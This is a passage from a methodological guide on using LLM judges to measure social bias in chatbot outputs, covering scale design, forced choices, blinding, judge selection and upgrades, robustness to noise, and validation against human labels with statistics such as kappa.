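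One remedy is to let the judge answer in its own words and have a second model label the answer. When the same study tried this with the dilemmas, two labeling models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 free-text answers and almost never disagreed on the label. The evaluator pays for extra model calls, but no longer has to worry about which option came first in the judge's prompt.

An LLM judge that has never seen a particular ethnic stereotype could answer "no" when asked whether a reply contains one. One remedy is to add an "unclear" option. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer, and that offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduces this tendency.

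### Numbered scales

Unlike a yes-or-no label, a scale can record that one reply is more biased than another. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* finds that binary and continuous formats also lead to different judgements, even in a task as simple as rating sentiment.

A judge should give the same verdict whether 5 means "excellent" or "terrible". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the meanings of the numbers and converting the new scores back (on a 1-to-5 scale, by subtracting them from 6). The researchers also ran the original scale twice, because a judge's scores can vary between runs.

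On a benchmark of text summaries, the judge Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores when nothing changed, but only 80.8% after the reversal. GPT-5.4 repeated about as many after the reversal (81.9%), but only 86.2% when nothing changed. The reversal therefore lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them.

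The benchmarks mostly measured the quality of answers, not social bias. But on the summaries, most judges were more sensitive to the reversal when they scored coherence or relevance, which take an overall impression, than when they checked a summary against its source. Scoring a stereotype also takes an overall impression. Averaging the scores from both directions is a simple precaution that brought individual scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, although most of the improvements were small and the method requires scoring each item twice.

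The range of the scale seems to matter less. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve people score 150 texts on three scales. Agreement between the models' and the people's average scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10, and 0.840 from 0 to 100. The best scale varied by task and by judge, and for open-ended chatbot answers it was 0 to 10. Each task had only 25 texts, so some of this variation may be chance.

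They also compared each judge's own scores across the three scales. Agreement averaged 0.949 for a set of texts about toxicity but only 0.740 for open-ended answers. An evaluator can therefore score toxicity fairly safely on any of these scales. For a vaguer construct such as condescension, the evaluator should describe each point on the scale in words and should not compare the results with those from a study that used another scale.

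### Forced choices

Some bias tests require a model to choose between a stereotyped answer and an alternative. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) examined what this choice measures by giving eight models tasks built from 200 stereotyped statements. Each response had to include both a fixed choice and a written explanation. Three LLM judges then decided by majority whether the explanation treated the stereotype as justified.

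The choice and the explanation disagreed in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. In 31.2% of all responses, the choice counted as biased but the explanation did not, and the reverse happened in only 3.0%. Scoring only the choices would therefore show far more bias than scoring only the explanations.

Gan and colleagues do not treat either a model's forced choices or its explanations as the correct measure of bias. Forced choices may exaggerate bias, since a model might complete a sentence with the stereotyped ending because it is common, then write that the stereotype is unfair. But explanations may understate bias if training has taught the model to reject stereotypes that still affect its choices. The LLM judges also made mistakes, and on a sample of deliberately difficult cases their labels for explanations matched the final human labels only 75.9% of the time. Requiring both a choice and an explanation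 also changed the choices, which matched those from the ordinary format in only 61.2% of comparable cases.

A forced choice causes a similar problem when a judge compares two replies. If the only permitted answers are "A is more biased" and "B is more biased", the judge has to pick one even when neither is biased. The options should include "neither" and "both equally".

Gan and colleagues also found that asking a question in three equivalent wordings changed 10.5% of the choices, compared with 6.3% for asking it three times in the same wording. They calculated that 200 responses per model from one prompt template gave an average error of 10.63 percentage points, measured against the result from all 360 templates. Drawing the 200 responses at random from all templates and statements reduced the error to 1.86 points. An evaluator who can collect only a limited number of responses should therefore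 spread them across many prompts rather than repeat one.

### Decide whether the judge sees the group

Hiding which group a reply is about prevents the judge from scoring it more harshly because of that group. To score qualities such as warmth or level of detail, the evaluator can first replace names and pronouns with neutral terms, much as Sheng and colleagues did for the people who labelled their regard data.

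Hiding the group from the judge does not work for stereotyping, which depends on the group. For example, a judge cannot determine whether "Person is always happy to help the engineers with their notes" fits a stereotype if the person's gender is hidden. A possible compromise is to keep the group hidden but ask the judge a more factual question, such as whether the person leads or assists, and have a program compare the answers for women and men.

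When the judge has to see which group a text concerns, the evaluator can test whether its scores depend on the identity words or on the rest of the text. Pauli and colleagues were concerned that GPT-4o might rate messages as warmer just because they were addressed to women. They replaced gendered terms in Llama 3.3 70B's replies with neutral ones (such as "human" for "man") and had GPT-4o score the replies again. Across the 19 features, the correlation between the original and new scores was 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for arguments.

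This is good evidence that the gendered words did not determine which features differed most between women and men. But these are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the differences, not their size. For example, if the original differences for three features are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, and neutralising the text lowers each by 0.2, the new differences are +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The rank correlation is 1, even though every difference has shifted and one has changed sign. The evaluator should also compare the differences themselves.

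Swapping the group words, as is done to test classifiers, is more demanding than removing them, because it gives the judge a false cue. Neither test removes less obvious clues, such as a mention of a football team or a beauty salon, which could still reveal the group.

### Ask for reasons, but check what they change

A judge is easier to check when it gives reasons for its scores. OpenAI's grader lists the problems in a reply before it gives a score, so someone can see whether a high score came from a real fault or a misreading. Anthropic uses token probabilities, which show how confident the judge is.

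The evidence on whether reasoning makes judges more accurate is mixed. Feuer and colleagues found that it brought verdicts closer to the criteria. The unexplained share fell from about 60% to 52% for QwQ-32B, and by a similar or larger amount for DeepSeek-R1-32B. But Song and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tends to strengthen the lean towards "no".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the type of error. Reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's combined effect 0.70 closer to zero. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the combined effect barely changed, but the hidden preference for affirmative answers fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

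A judge also may not reason even when asked to. On the "low" reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. Evaluators who compare a judge with and without reasoning should therefore record how much reasoning it produced, not just the setting.

### Choose the judge model and keep it fixed

A judge model may favour replies that resemble its own. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to score several models, including GPT-5 thinking itself, and the GPT-5 models scored best. That ranking may be accurate, but a judge that shared those models' blind spots would produce the same result. On Anthropic's test, the Claude judge scored Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models, which is some evidence against simple favouritism.

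Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, criticised that model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) because most of it consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. His criticism covered the whole report, not just the political test. Anthropic had already partly answered it for the political test, where GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85%.

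The 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the six models' scores averaged about 90%, and two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic also found a correlation of 0.86 between the scores Claude and GPT-5 gave the models, but a handful of models is too few to estimate a correlation precisely, especially when one scores far below the rest.

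Pauli and colleagues also replaced their judge, GPT-4o, with Qwen2.5-72B. The new results correlated with the original results at 0.852 for messages and 0.814 for arguments, so changing the judge affected the order of the 19 features more than removing the gendered words did. The broad pattern remained, but correlations at this level do not rule out sign changes in individual features.

Finally, the evaluator should record the exact version of the judge and of the program around it. For the Claude Sonnet 5 system card (2026), Anthropic still used the 1,350 pairs and a Claude grader, but had changed how the program handled replies that were partly in unusual formats, such as separate documents. The change slightly altered the scores of older models. Anthropic left Claude Fable 5 out of the comparison because it had not rerun that model with the new program. Sonnet 5 and the two older models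 were within about one percentage point of one another on even-handedness, so using a score from the old program for one of them could easily have changed their order.

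## Testing whether a result survives a change of judge or of surface text

Most decisions about a judge, such as which prompt and model to use, have several reasonable answers. An evaluator who tries only one combination sees only one of the many group differences that the same replies could have produced. Repeating the analysis with other choices shows how much these decisions matter.

### Rerun the analysis under every reasonable setting

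Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, break it into four steps: list the decisions, find reasonable alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis under all the rest. Someone testing a chatbot should also use the same replies in every run, because new replies would change the result even if the judge stayed the same.

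Suppose an evaluator can choose among three judge models, two definitions of stereotyping (one broad, one narrow) and two directions for a 1-to-5 scale, which makes 12 settings. The group differences in this table are invented, and a positive number means the replies about group A are more stereotyped.

| Judge | Broad definition, 5 is worst | Broad definition, 1 is worst | Narrow definition, 5 is worst | Narrow definition, 1 is worst |
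|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.31 | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Model 2 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Model 3 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

The differences range from −0.11 to +0.31, with a median of about +0.1, and nine of the 12 are positive. All six results with the broad definition are positive, while the narrow definition gives three positive and three negative results, with an average close to zero. The evaluator can report that replies about group A are more stereotyped in the broad sense and that the narrow-sense result depends on the judge, which is more informative than reporting that 75% of settings agree.

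It is also easy to mistake the 75% for the probability that group A really is treated worse. If the evaluator added ten paraphrases of the broad definition and all of them gave positive results, the share would rise to 96% with hardly any new evidence. (The judges could also all be wrong in the same way.)

Deciding which settings are reasonable gives the evaluator another way to steer the result. Linde and colleagues therefore recommend publicly registering a small set of important combinations before the analysis. Keeping the set small also saves resources. They also want researchers to report the settings that failed. This matters for bias scores because a judge may refuse to score texts that contain slurs. If those texts are mostly about one group, leaving them out changes the measured difference between groups.

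Rerunning an analysis can strengthen a finding or weaken it. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of how much news outlets write about China, using 144 combinations of analysis decisions. Every estimate had the same sign as the original, although some of the intervals included zero. A well-known claim that hurricanes with feminine names do more damage did not hold up under the same kind of reanalysis. Word lists need this test as much as judges do. Linde and colleagues cite a comparison of 37 sentiment dictionaries for news in which switching dictionaries could reverse a finding.

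### How often a single setting gives the wrong answer

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The test used 18 language models, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels.

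They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones, which has the same form as a group difference in a bias study. They ran each comparison once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

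| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed signs | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (smallest Llama) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The false positives are a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns are shares of those for which they did. The overall risk is half the sum of the three columns, so the two groups of hypotheses count equally. The risk is about 31% for the best models. It varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks about ideology.

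Even when the conclusions were correct, the estimated differences were off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. GPT-4o's estimate was within 10% of the size found with human labels for only 2.7% of the differences it correctly detected.

The 31% figure needs some care because the human labels are themselves an estimate. It also counts as an error a case where the p-value is 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with a model's labels, even though the two results are practically the same. Baumann and colleagues found that when GPT-4o led to a wrong conclusion, its estimate differed significantly from the human one in 61% of cases. The other 39% may have been accidents of the threshold. The models tested are also old. Risk fell as models became more capable, so current judges would probably do better, although the gains were shrinking. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut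 the risk for Llama by 13.6 points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5.

### What a motivated analyst could find

The average risk applies to someone who picks a reasonable setting without looking at the results. Baumann and colleagues also asked what someone could achieve by trying every setting and reporting the most convenient one. In 94.4% of cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. In 98.1% of cases with a real difference, at least one combination hid it, and in 68.3% at least one reversed its sign.

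With GPT-4o, the average rate of reversals was 4%, so the 68% figure does not mean that a typical sign is wrong 68% of the time. The two figures are so far apart because the analyst can search roughly 100 settings. If each setting had an independent 1.1% chance of reversing the sign, at least one of the 100 would do so about 67% of the time.

The search also included some very weak models, which a sceptical reader would probably not accept. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a reversal was possible in 19.9% of cases. This fell to 13.3% if two prompts for the same model had to give the reversed result, and to 14.5% if two of the best models had to give it with the same prompt. Requiring a second setting makes cheating harder, but it is still possible in about one case in seven. Readers of a bias study should ask how many settings the evaluator tried, and give more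 weight to a result if the evaluator chose the settings in advance and reported all of them.

### Why some results are more fragile than others

Results near the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable. When human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. This is partly because changing a few verdicts can move such a result across the threshold. In the earlier example with 500 replies per group, a difference had to reach 3.8 percentage points to be significant, and each reply accounted for 0.2 points. A 4-point difference would lose significance if the judge changed its verdict on two replies, while a 10-point difference would lose it only after more than 30 changes.

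An evaluator normally has only the judge's p-value, but can use it as a similar warning sign, because false discoveries were also most common when the models' p-values were close to 0.05. Error rates remained substantial well away from that threshold, so even a very small p-value did not guarantee a correct result.

Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to see which factors predicted a wrong conclusion. Of the variation the regression explained, 56.6% came from whether the analysis had found a significant difference, 20.8% from the task, 10.2% from the distance to the threshold, and 7.7% from how accurately the model labelled texts. Prompt style accounted for about 0.1%.

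A particular change of wording can still reverse a particular result, even though a detailed prompt does little to lower the average risk once accuracy is taken into account. The regression explained only 15% of the variation. It recorded only whether each prompt included examples and whether it was detailed, and it held labelling accuracy constant, although a better prompt helps mainly by improving accuracy. For many models, the best and worst prompts for a task differed in accuracy score by more than 10 points on average.

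Judges sometimes disagree because of the texts or the instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers label texts from 14 political science studies using the same instructions. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the students. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among the students and between the students and the models.

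Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. The two results are compatible because they had removed the texts on which human labellers disagreed. When results differ between settings, an evaluator should start by reading the replies that received different verdicts. If those replies share a feature, such as a compliment that could also be condescending, the definition probably needs another sentence.

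### What 21 remedies achieved

Baumann and colleagues then tested whether a limited number of human labels could prevent wrong conclusions. They compared three ways to choose the texts for people to label, three ways to use the labels, and three ways to pick the model. After removing redundant combinations, they had 21.

| Use of the human labels | False positives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse only the texts that people labelled | About 10% with 100 labels | Misses many real differences when the sample is small |
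| Add the model's labels for all other texts | 30% to 38% | Keeps the model's errors |
| Add the model's labels, then correct statistically for its errors | Close to the intended 5% with the better method | Can miss far more real differences (up to 60 points more) |

Using only human labels worked best on average. With 1,000 of them, the overall risk fell to about 20%. The choice of texts to label made little difference, so simple random sampling was good enough. Picking the model that did best on the labelled texts lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

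The rate of false positives with 100 human labels is low partly because an analysis of 100 texts rarely finds anything significant. Random labels had a false-positive rate of only 8% for a similar reason. Even 1,000 labels, or 500 per group, are too few to detect the 1-point difference in the earlier chatbot example. Baumann and colleagues found that adding labels from a strong model could reduce the overall risk when people can label only very few texts.

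### Typos and other surface noise

The tests so far change only the judge. An evaluator can also keep the same judge and change the texts in ways that should not affect the result, such as adding misspellings. Chatbots rarely misspell words unless a user asks for a casual style, but evaluators also use judges to score forum posts and other hastily typed text.

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with 42 questions that invite a stereotype. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. They filled in each question with 91 pairs of names, making 3,822 items, and a language model wrote a response to each. Four judges then decided whether each response pointed to the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues counted a verdict for either person as biased and "neither" as neutral.

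They added five kinds of noise: typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation and capitals, informal spelling with particles such as "lah" from several varieties of English, and a mixture of the first three. They compared each judge's verdicts on the noisy text with its verdicts on the clean text. The table shows the results for typos at the level they consider realistic, where each word had a 30% chance of being misspelled.

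| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 | 1.3 |

The ratio of 120 comes from the weakest judge, a small model from 2024. For GPT-5.4, the two kinds of change were about equally common, and with mixed noise the order reversed (28 against 38), although neither gap was statistically significant. The effect in the Llama judge was consistent across questions. With mixed noise, changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse on 41 of the 42 questions and tied on the other.

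Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole response to conclude that it favours neither person, but needs only a fragment to pick one of them. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The typos also corrupted the names, so the judge may instead have matched a garbled name to the wrong person.

The study measures whether verdicts are stable. It does not check whether the original verdicts were right, or whether the person a judge picked after the noise was added was the one the stereotype would suggest. For a question about stamina and two names, there may be no such person. "Fabricates bias" is therefore a strong description of a judge that switches from "neither" to one of the two people.

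### When noise creates a false group difference

Noise distorts a comparison between groups most when one group's texts contain more of it. Suppose 20% of the texts about each group are biased, but only the texts about group B have typos. In the study, the Llama judge changed about 11% of its neutral verdicts to biased ones. At that rate, it would label 20% of the texts about A and about 29% of those about B as biased, a false difference of 9 points. With GPT-5.4's error rates, the false difference would be about 1 point.

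If both groups' texts are equally noisy, the measured difference between them only shrinks, as it does with any instrument that has the same error rates for both. With true rates of 10% and 30%, the Llama judge would show a difference of about 18 points instead of 20.

An evaluator can count the misspellings in each group's texts. If the counts differ, the evaluator can correct the spelling in a copy of the texts, or add typos to the cleaner group, and score the texts again to see whether the result changes. This works for accidental errors but not for dialect, where standardizing the spelling would remove part of the writer's language.

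A judge that gave every text the same score would pass all of these stability tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the verdict to change after a small edit that alters the construct, as well as to stay the same after an edit that does not. For stereotyping, the evaluator could change "Maria helps the engineers with their notes" to "Maria helps the engineers with their designs" and see whether the score falls. A few dozen such pairs would show whether a stable judge also responds to changes in stereotyping.

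### Replacing the judge with a newer or larger model

Evaluators eventually have to replace the judge, because providers withdraw old models and newer ones seem better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) looked at upgrading to larger versions of the same model, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B, and at upgrading through four successive releases of a commercial model, from MiniMax-M2 to M2.7.

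Across three sets of paired answers, only two of 18 upgrades from one judge version to the next significantly improved accuracy after correction for the number of tests. Both were from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, and on one of these datasets accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax releases was significantly better than the one before. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%), and no judge came first on every dataset.

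Better judges were less sensitive to irrelevant details, but those details still changed some of their verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. The newest MiniMax release was at the top of that range, so a newer version can be slightly more sensitive to answer order.

These datasets measure the general quality of answers, and the findings may not carry over to bias. As with classifiers, accuracy also doesn't show which group the errors affect. Two judges that are each right about 86% of pairs can disagree on as many as 28% of them. In a small test on descriptions of businesses, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that labels differed significantly between versions of Anthropic's models and between versions of Google's, but that versions of OpenAI's models produced identical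 patterns.

Changing the judge can make the chatbot seem to have improved, as retraining Perspective could. To rule this out, the evaluator can save some old replies and score them with both judges. Suppose the group difference was +2.0 for last year's chatbot under the old judge and is +0.5 for this year's under the new one. If last year's replies also show a difference of +0.5 under the new judge, the whole drop comes from the change of judge.

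Without detailed logs, an evaluator may be unable to explain a change in the results. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and some pairs' final verdicts were over 30 points more accurate than their first-round ones. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate, because the program had recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened.

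### Separating the judge's effect from the prompt's

Once several judges have scored the same replies, the evaluator can analyse all the scores together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a statistical model for this. In simplified form, it treats each score as the result of a sum:

underlying score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + item effect + grader-by-item effect

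The grader effect is how harsh or lenient a particular LLM judge or human grader is. The model effect is how well the language model under test does, and the item effect is how high or low scores on a particular question tend to be. The last term allows for a grader being unusually harsh on particular questions. The statistical model then estimates the cut-offs that turn the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10, so the step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10.

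In a bias study, an evaluator could replace the model effect with a group effect, use matched prompts as the items, and add a grader-by-group effect. Invented average scores show why the grader-by-group effect is necessary.

| Judge | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Judge 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Judge 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Judge 2 is a full point harsher than Judge 1 but finds the same difference between groups. Judge 3 gives group A the same average as Judge 1 but reverses the result. Judge 2's harshness would greatly lower its score on an ordinary measure of agreement, although only Judge 3's ratings contradict the conclusion.

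Dubois and colleagues show the same point with simulated scores. Agreement between graders was worse than chance, mainly because the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the language models. Agreement was much higher after adjusting for each grader's general harshness or leniency. All their examples are simulated, so they show how to do the analysis but not how large these effects are in real judges.

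The method also gives an uncertainty interval for each effect, which helps to show whether Judge 3 really differs or only appears to by chance in a small sample. With many graders, a version of the model estimates separate averages for people and for language models, and uses the data from each type to improve the estimates for graders with few scores. But the model cannot identify which judge is right. If all the judges are half a point too harsh on group A, the extra half point becomes part of the group effect, and the evaluator can detect it only with evidence from outside the judges, such as human labels.

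## Validating automated scores against human labels

To detect an error that all the judges share, the evaluator needs human labels for some of the texts and must compare those labels with the automated scores separately for each group. Word lists and classifiers need the same check, although most recent research on it concerns LLM judges.

### Draw a sample with enough biased texts

The sample for human labelling should come from the replies the evaluator wants to measure, because a judge that recognises crude insults may still miss subtle stereotypes. It should also contain enough texts about each group to estimate the judge's errors for that group separately.

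Biased replies are usually rare. If 10% of replies are biased, a random sample of 100 contains about 10 biased ones, and an estimate of the judge's sensitivity from those 10 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Finding 100 biased replies this way would require labelling about 1,000 replies per group. Evaluators can label fewer by sampling more heavily from the replies that the judge flagged, but they then have to correct for the uneven sampling when they calculate sensitivity.

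In an invented example, a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 replies about one group. People then label random samples of 300 flagged and 300 unflagged replies.

| | All replies | Labelled | Biased among the labelled | Estimated biased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 300 | 20 | 600 |

The judge flagged about 400 of 1,000 biased replies, a sensitivity of 40%. The unweighted labels give 86%, because the judge flagged 120 of the 140 replies that people labelled as biased. They overstate sensitivity because each flagged reply in the labelled sample represents only 3.3 replies, while each unflagged one represents 30. The estimate of 600 missed replies is based on just 20 labelled ones, so the evaluator should probably use more of the labels on unflagged replies.

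### Keep the raters blind and save every label

At least three people should label each text independently. They should not see the judge's score, which could sway them, and they should get the flagged and unflagged texts in random order.

Raters also should not know which group a text concerns, unless the label depends on it. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, masked the user's name before people rated a chatbot's replies. Masking doesn't work for stereotyping, with either human raters or LLM judges, because that label depends on the group. The evaluator can still test the raters by giving some of them a text with an ordinary insult and others a copy with the group terms swapped. If the labels change with the group, the raters themselves have a differential error.

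The human raters and the LLM judge should use the same definition of bias. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* that LLM judges tended to confuse acknowledging a bias with expressing one. Human raters could also be misled by a reply that mentions a stereotype to question it, so the instructions should cover that case.

The evaluator should save every rater's label, not just the majority or the average. It also helps to split the labelled texts in two, using one half to improve the judge's prompt and the other to measure its errors. If the same texts serve both purposes, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

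### Why 88% agreement can be poor

Suppose a person and a judge each call 10 of 100 texts biased, and give the same label to 88 of them.

| | Judge: biased | Judge: not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: biased | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Human: not biased | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Agreement of 88% sounds good, but a judge that never called anything biased would agree with the person on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both had given out the same numbers of labels at random:

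kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, the judge and the person would both say "biased" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of texts and "not biased" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge found only 4 of the 10 texts that the person marked as biased.

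Kappa can be negative even when raw agreement is high. If two judges each flag 2 texts out of 100 but never the same ones, they agree on 96% of the texts and have a kappa of −0.02. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases in which safety judges had high raw agreement but near-zero or negative agreement after correction for chance.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges, using about 541,000 judgments. The gap averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers; 23.7 on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers; and 10.2 on RewardBench, which pairs a good answer with a worse one.

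Chance agreement can't explain all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their kappa is probably lower because it seems to include the comparisons that people called ties, which their raw figure leaves out.

These benchmarks test general answer quality, not bias, so an evaluator cannot use their kappas to validate a bias judge. Their results also show that validation transfers poorly from one task to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable (0.992 out of 1), but its choices between the first and second answer were 19 points away from an even split.

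Kappa falls as the property becomes rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 8% has a kappa of 0.72 if half the texts are biased but only 0.54 if 8% are. Kappa also does not show whether the judge flags too many texts or too few, which determines how its errors change the measured difference between groups. The evaluator should therefore report sensitivity and the false-positive rate for each group alongside kappa.

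### What human studies of bias judges have found

Staab and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to score bias, from 1 to 5, in a chatbot's answers to questions that differed only in the user's sex, race or religion. In a study with 47 participants, they found that the model's scores correlated well with human judgement, and they concluded that it was a reasonable proxy for large-scale evaluation. A correlation shows that two sets of scores share a trend, but individual raters may still often disagree about a particular answer.

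This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, many of the answers were a page long, so participants read summaries of them. Summaries can lose differences in tone, which were among the most common biases in the study. Second, the researchers spread the 352 ratings across the judge's scores. This was a sensible way to include enough biased answers, but it produced an average score of about 2.8, whereas the chatbots they later tested averaged between 1.4 and 2.0. Correlations tend to be higher over a wide range of scores than among the mostly low scores of ordinary replies.

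In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that LLM judges' scores for general quality correlated poorly with human judgements when the systems being compared performed about equally well. For the same reason, LLM judges are probably also poor at detecting small differences between groups.

In a larger study, *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 language models write about 650,000 stories and identified 1,580 pairs of traits that the models linked unusually often, such as high income and being Jewish. Then 247 people in the UK and the same 23 models rated how far each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, from 1 to 5. The average human and model ratings correlated at 0.62.

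The models rated stereotypes about traits such as age, religion, income, education and immigration status as 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, and gender stereotypes as 0.12 points more harmful. If an evaluator used these models to compare gender stereotypes with stereotypes about income or religion, these errors alone would make the gender stereotypes look about 0.25 to 0.43 points more harmful. The study does not show whether the models rate stereotypes about women more accurately than stereotypes about men, which an evaluator comparing those two groups would need to know.

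When Le Jeune and colleagues reduced the ratings to "harmful" or "benign", the models matched the human panel 77% of the time. This figure can mislead in the same way as the 88% agreement above. People rated only 118 of the 784 pairs found across all languages combined as harmful, so a judge that called every pair benign would have matched the panel on about 85% of those pairs.

The panel was 90% White and entirely from the UK, although the stories were in ten languages, so it may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise. Le Jeune and colleagues describe the panel's ratings as one reference point, not a moral ground truth, and say that the list of traits on which models and people differ would probably change with a different panel.

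### Why a judge can seem to beat the raters

Abeliuk and colleagues tested whether chatbots gave different advice to users with upper-class and lower-class Chilean names. LLM judges scored how technical and how helpful each reply was. To check these scores, three people rated each of 198 replies. Most of the raters were co-authors.

| | Judge and average of three raters | One rater and another | Estimate: one more rater and average of three |
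|---|---|---|---|
| Technicality | 0.557 | 0.307 | 0.42 |
| Helpfulness | 0.423 | 0.147 | 0.22 |

The first two columns give the correlations that Abeliuk and colleagues report. The judges correlate much better with the average of three human ratings than individual raters do with one another. This is partly because averaging removes some of each rater's random error, so almost any score correlates better with an average than with a single rating, as Abeliuk and colleagues point out. The last column estimates how well an additional human rater would correlate with the same average, assuming that all raters are equally good. By this estimate, averaging accounts for nearly half of the judge's apparent advantage on technicality and about a quarter of it on helpfulness.

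The judges still do better, but the researchers had picked the judge model that agreed best with the human ratings for each quality, which also inflates the result. The helpfulness ratings were so inconsistent that only about a third of the variation in the three-person averages reflects something the raters had in common. A high correlation with such noisy ratings would be hard to achieve, so we could learn little about the judge from a low one.

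These judges score technicality and helpfulness, not bias. The bias result comes from comparing their scores between names, so the most important check is whether their errors are the same for replies to both groups of users, which an overall correlation with human labels cannot show.

### Can a judge stand in for people?

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted LLM judges too quickly. The usual evidence for a judge is that its scores correlate with human labels. This supports convergent validity only if the labels are themselves valid, and often nobody has shown that they are. Instructions to raters are frequently vague, and studies define the same quality differently.

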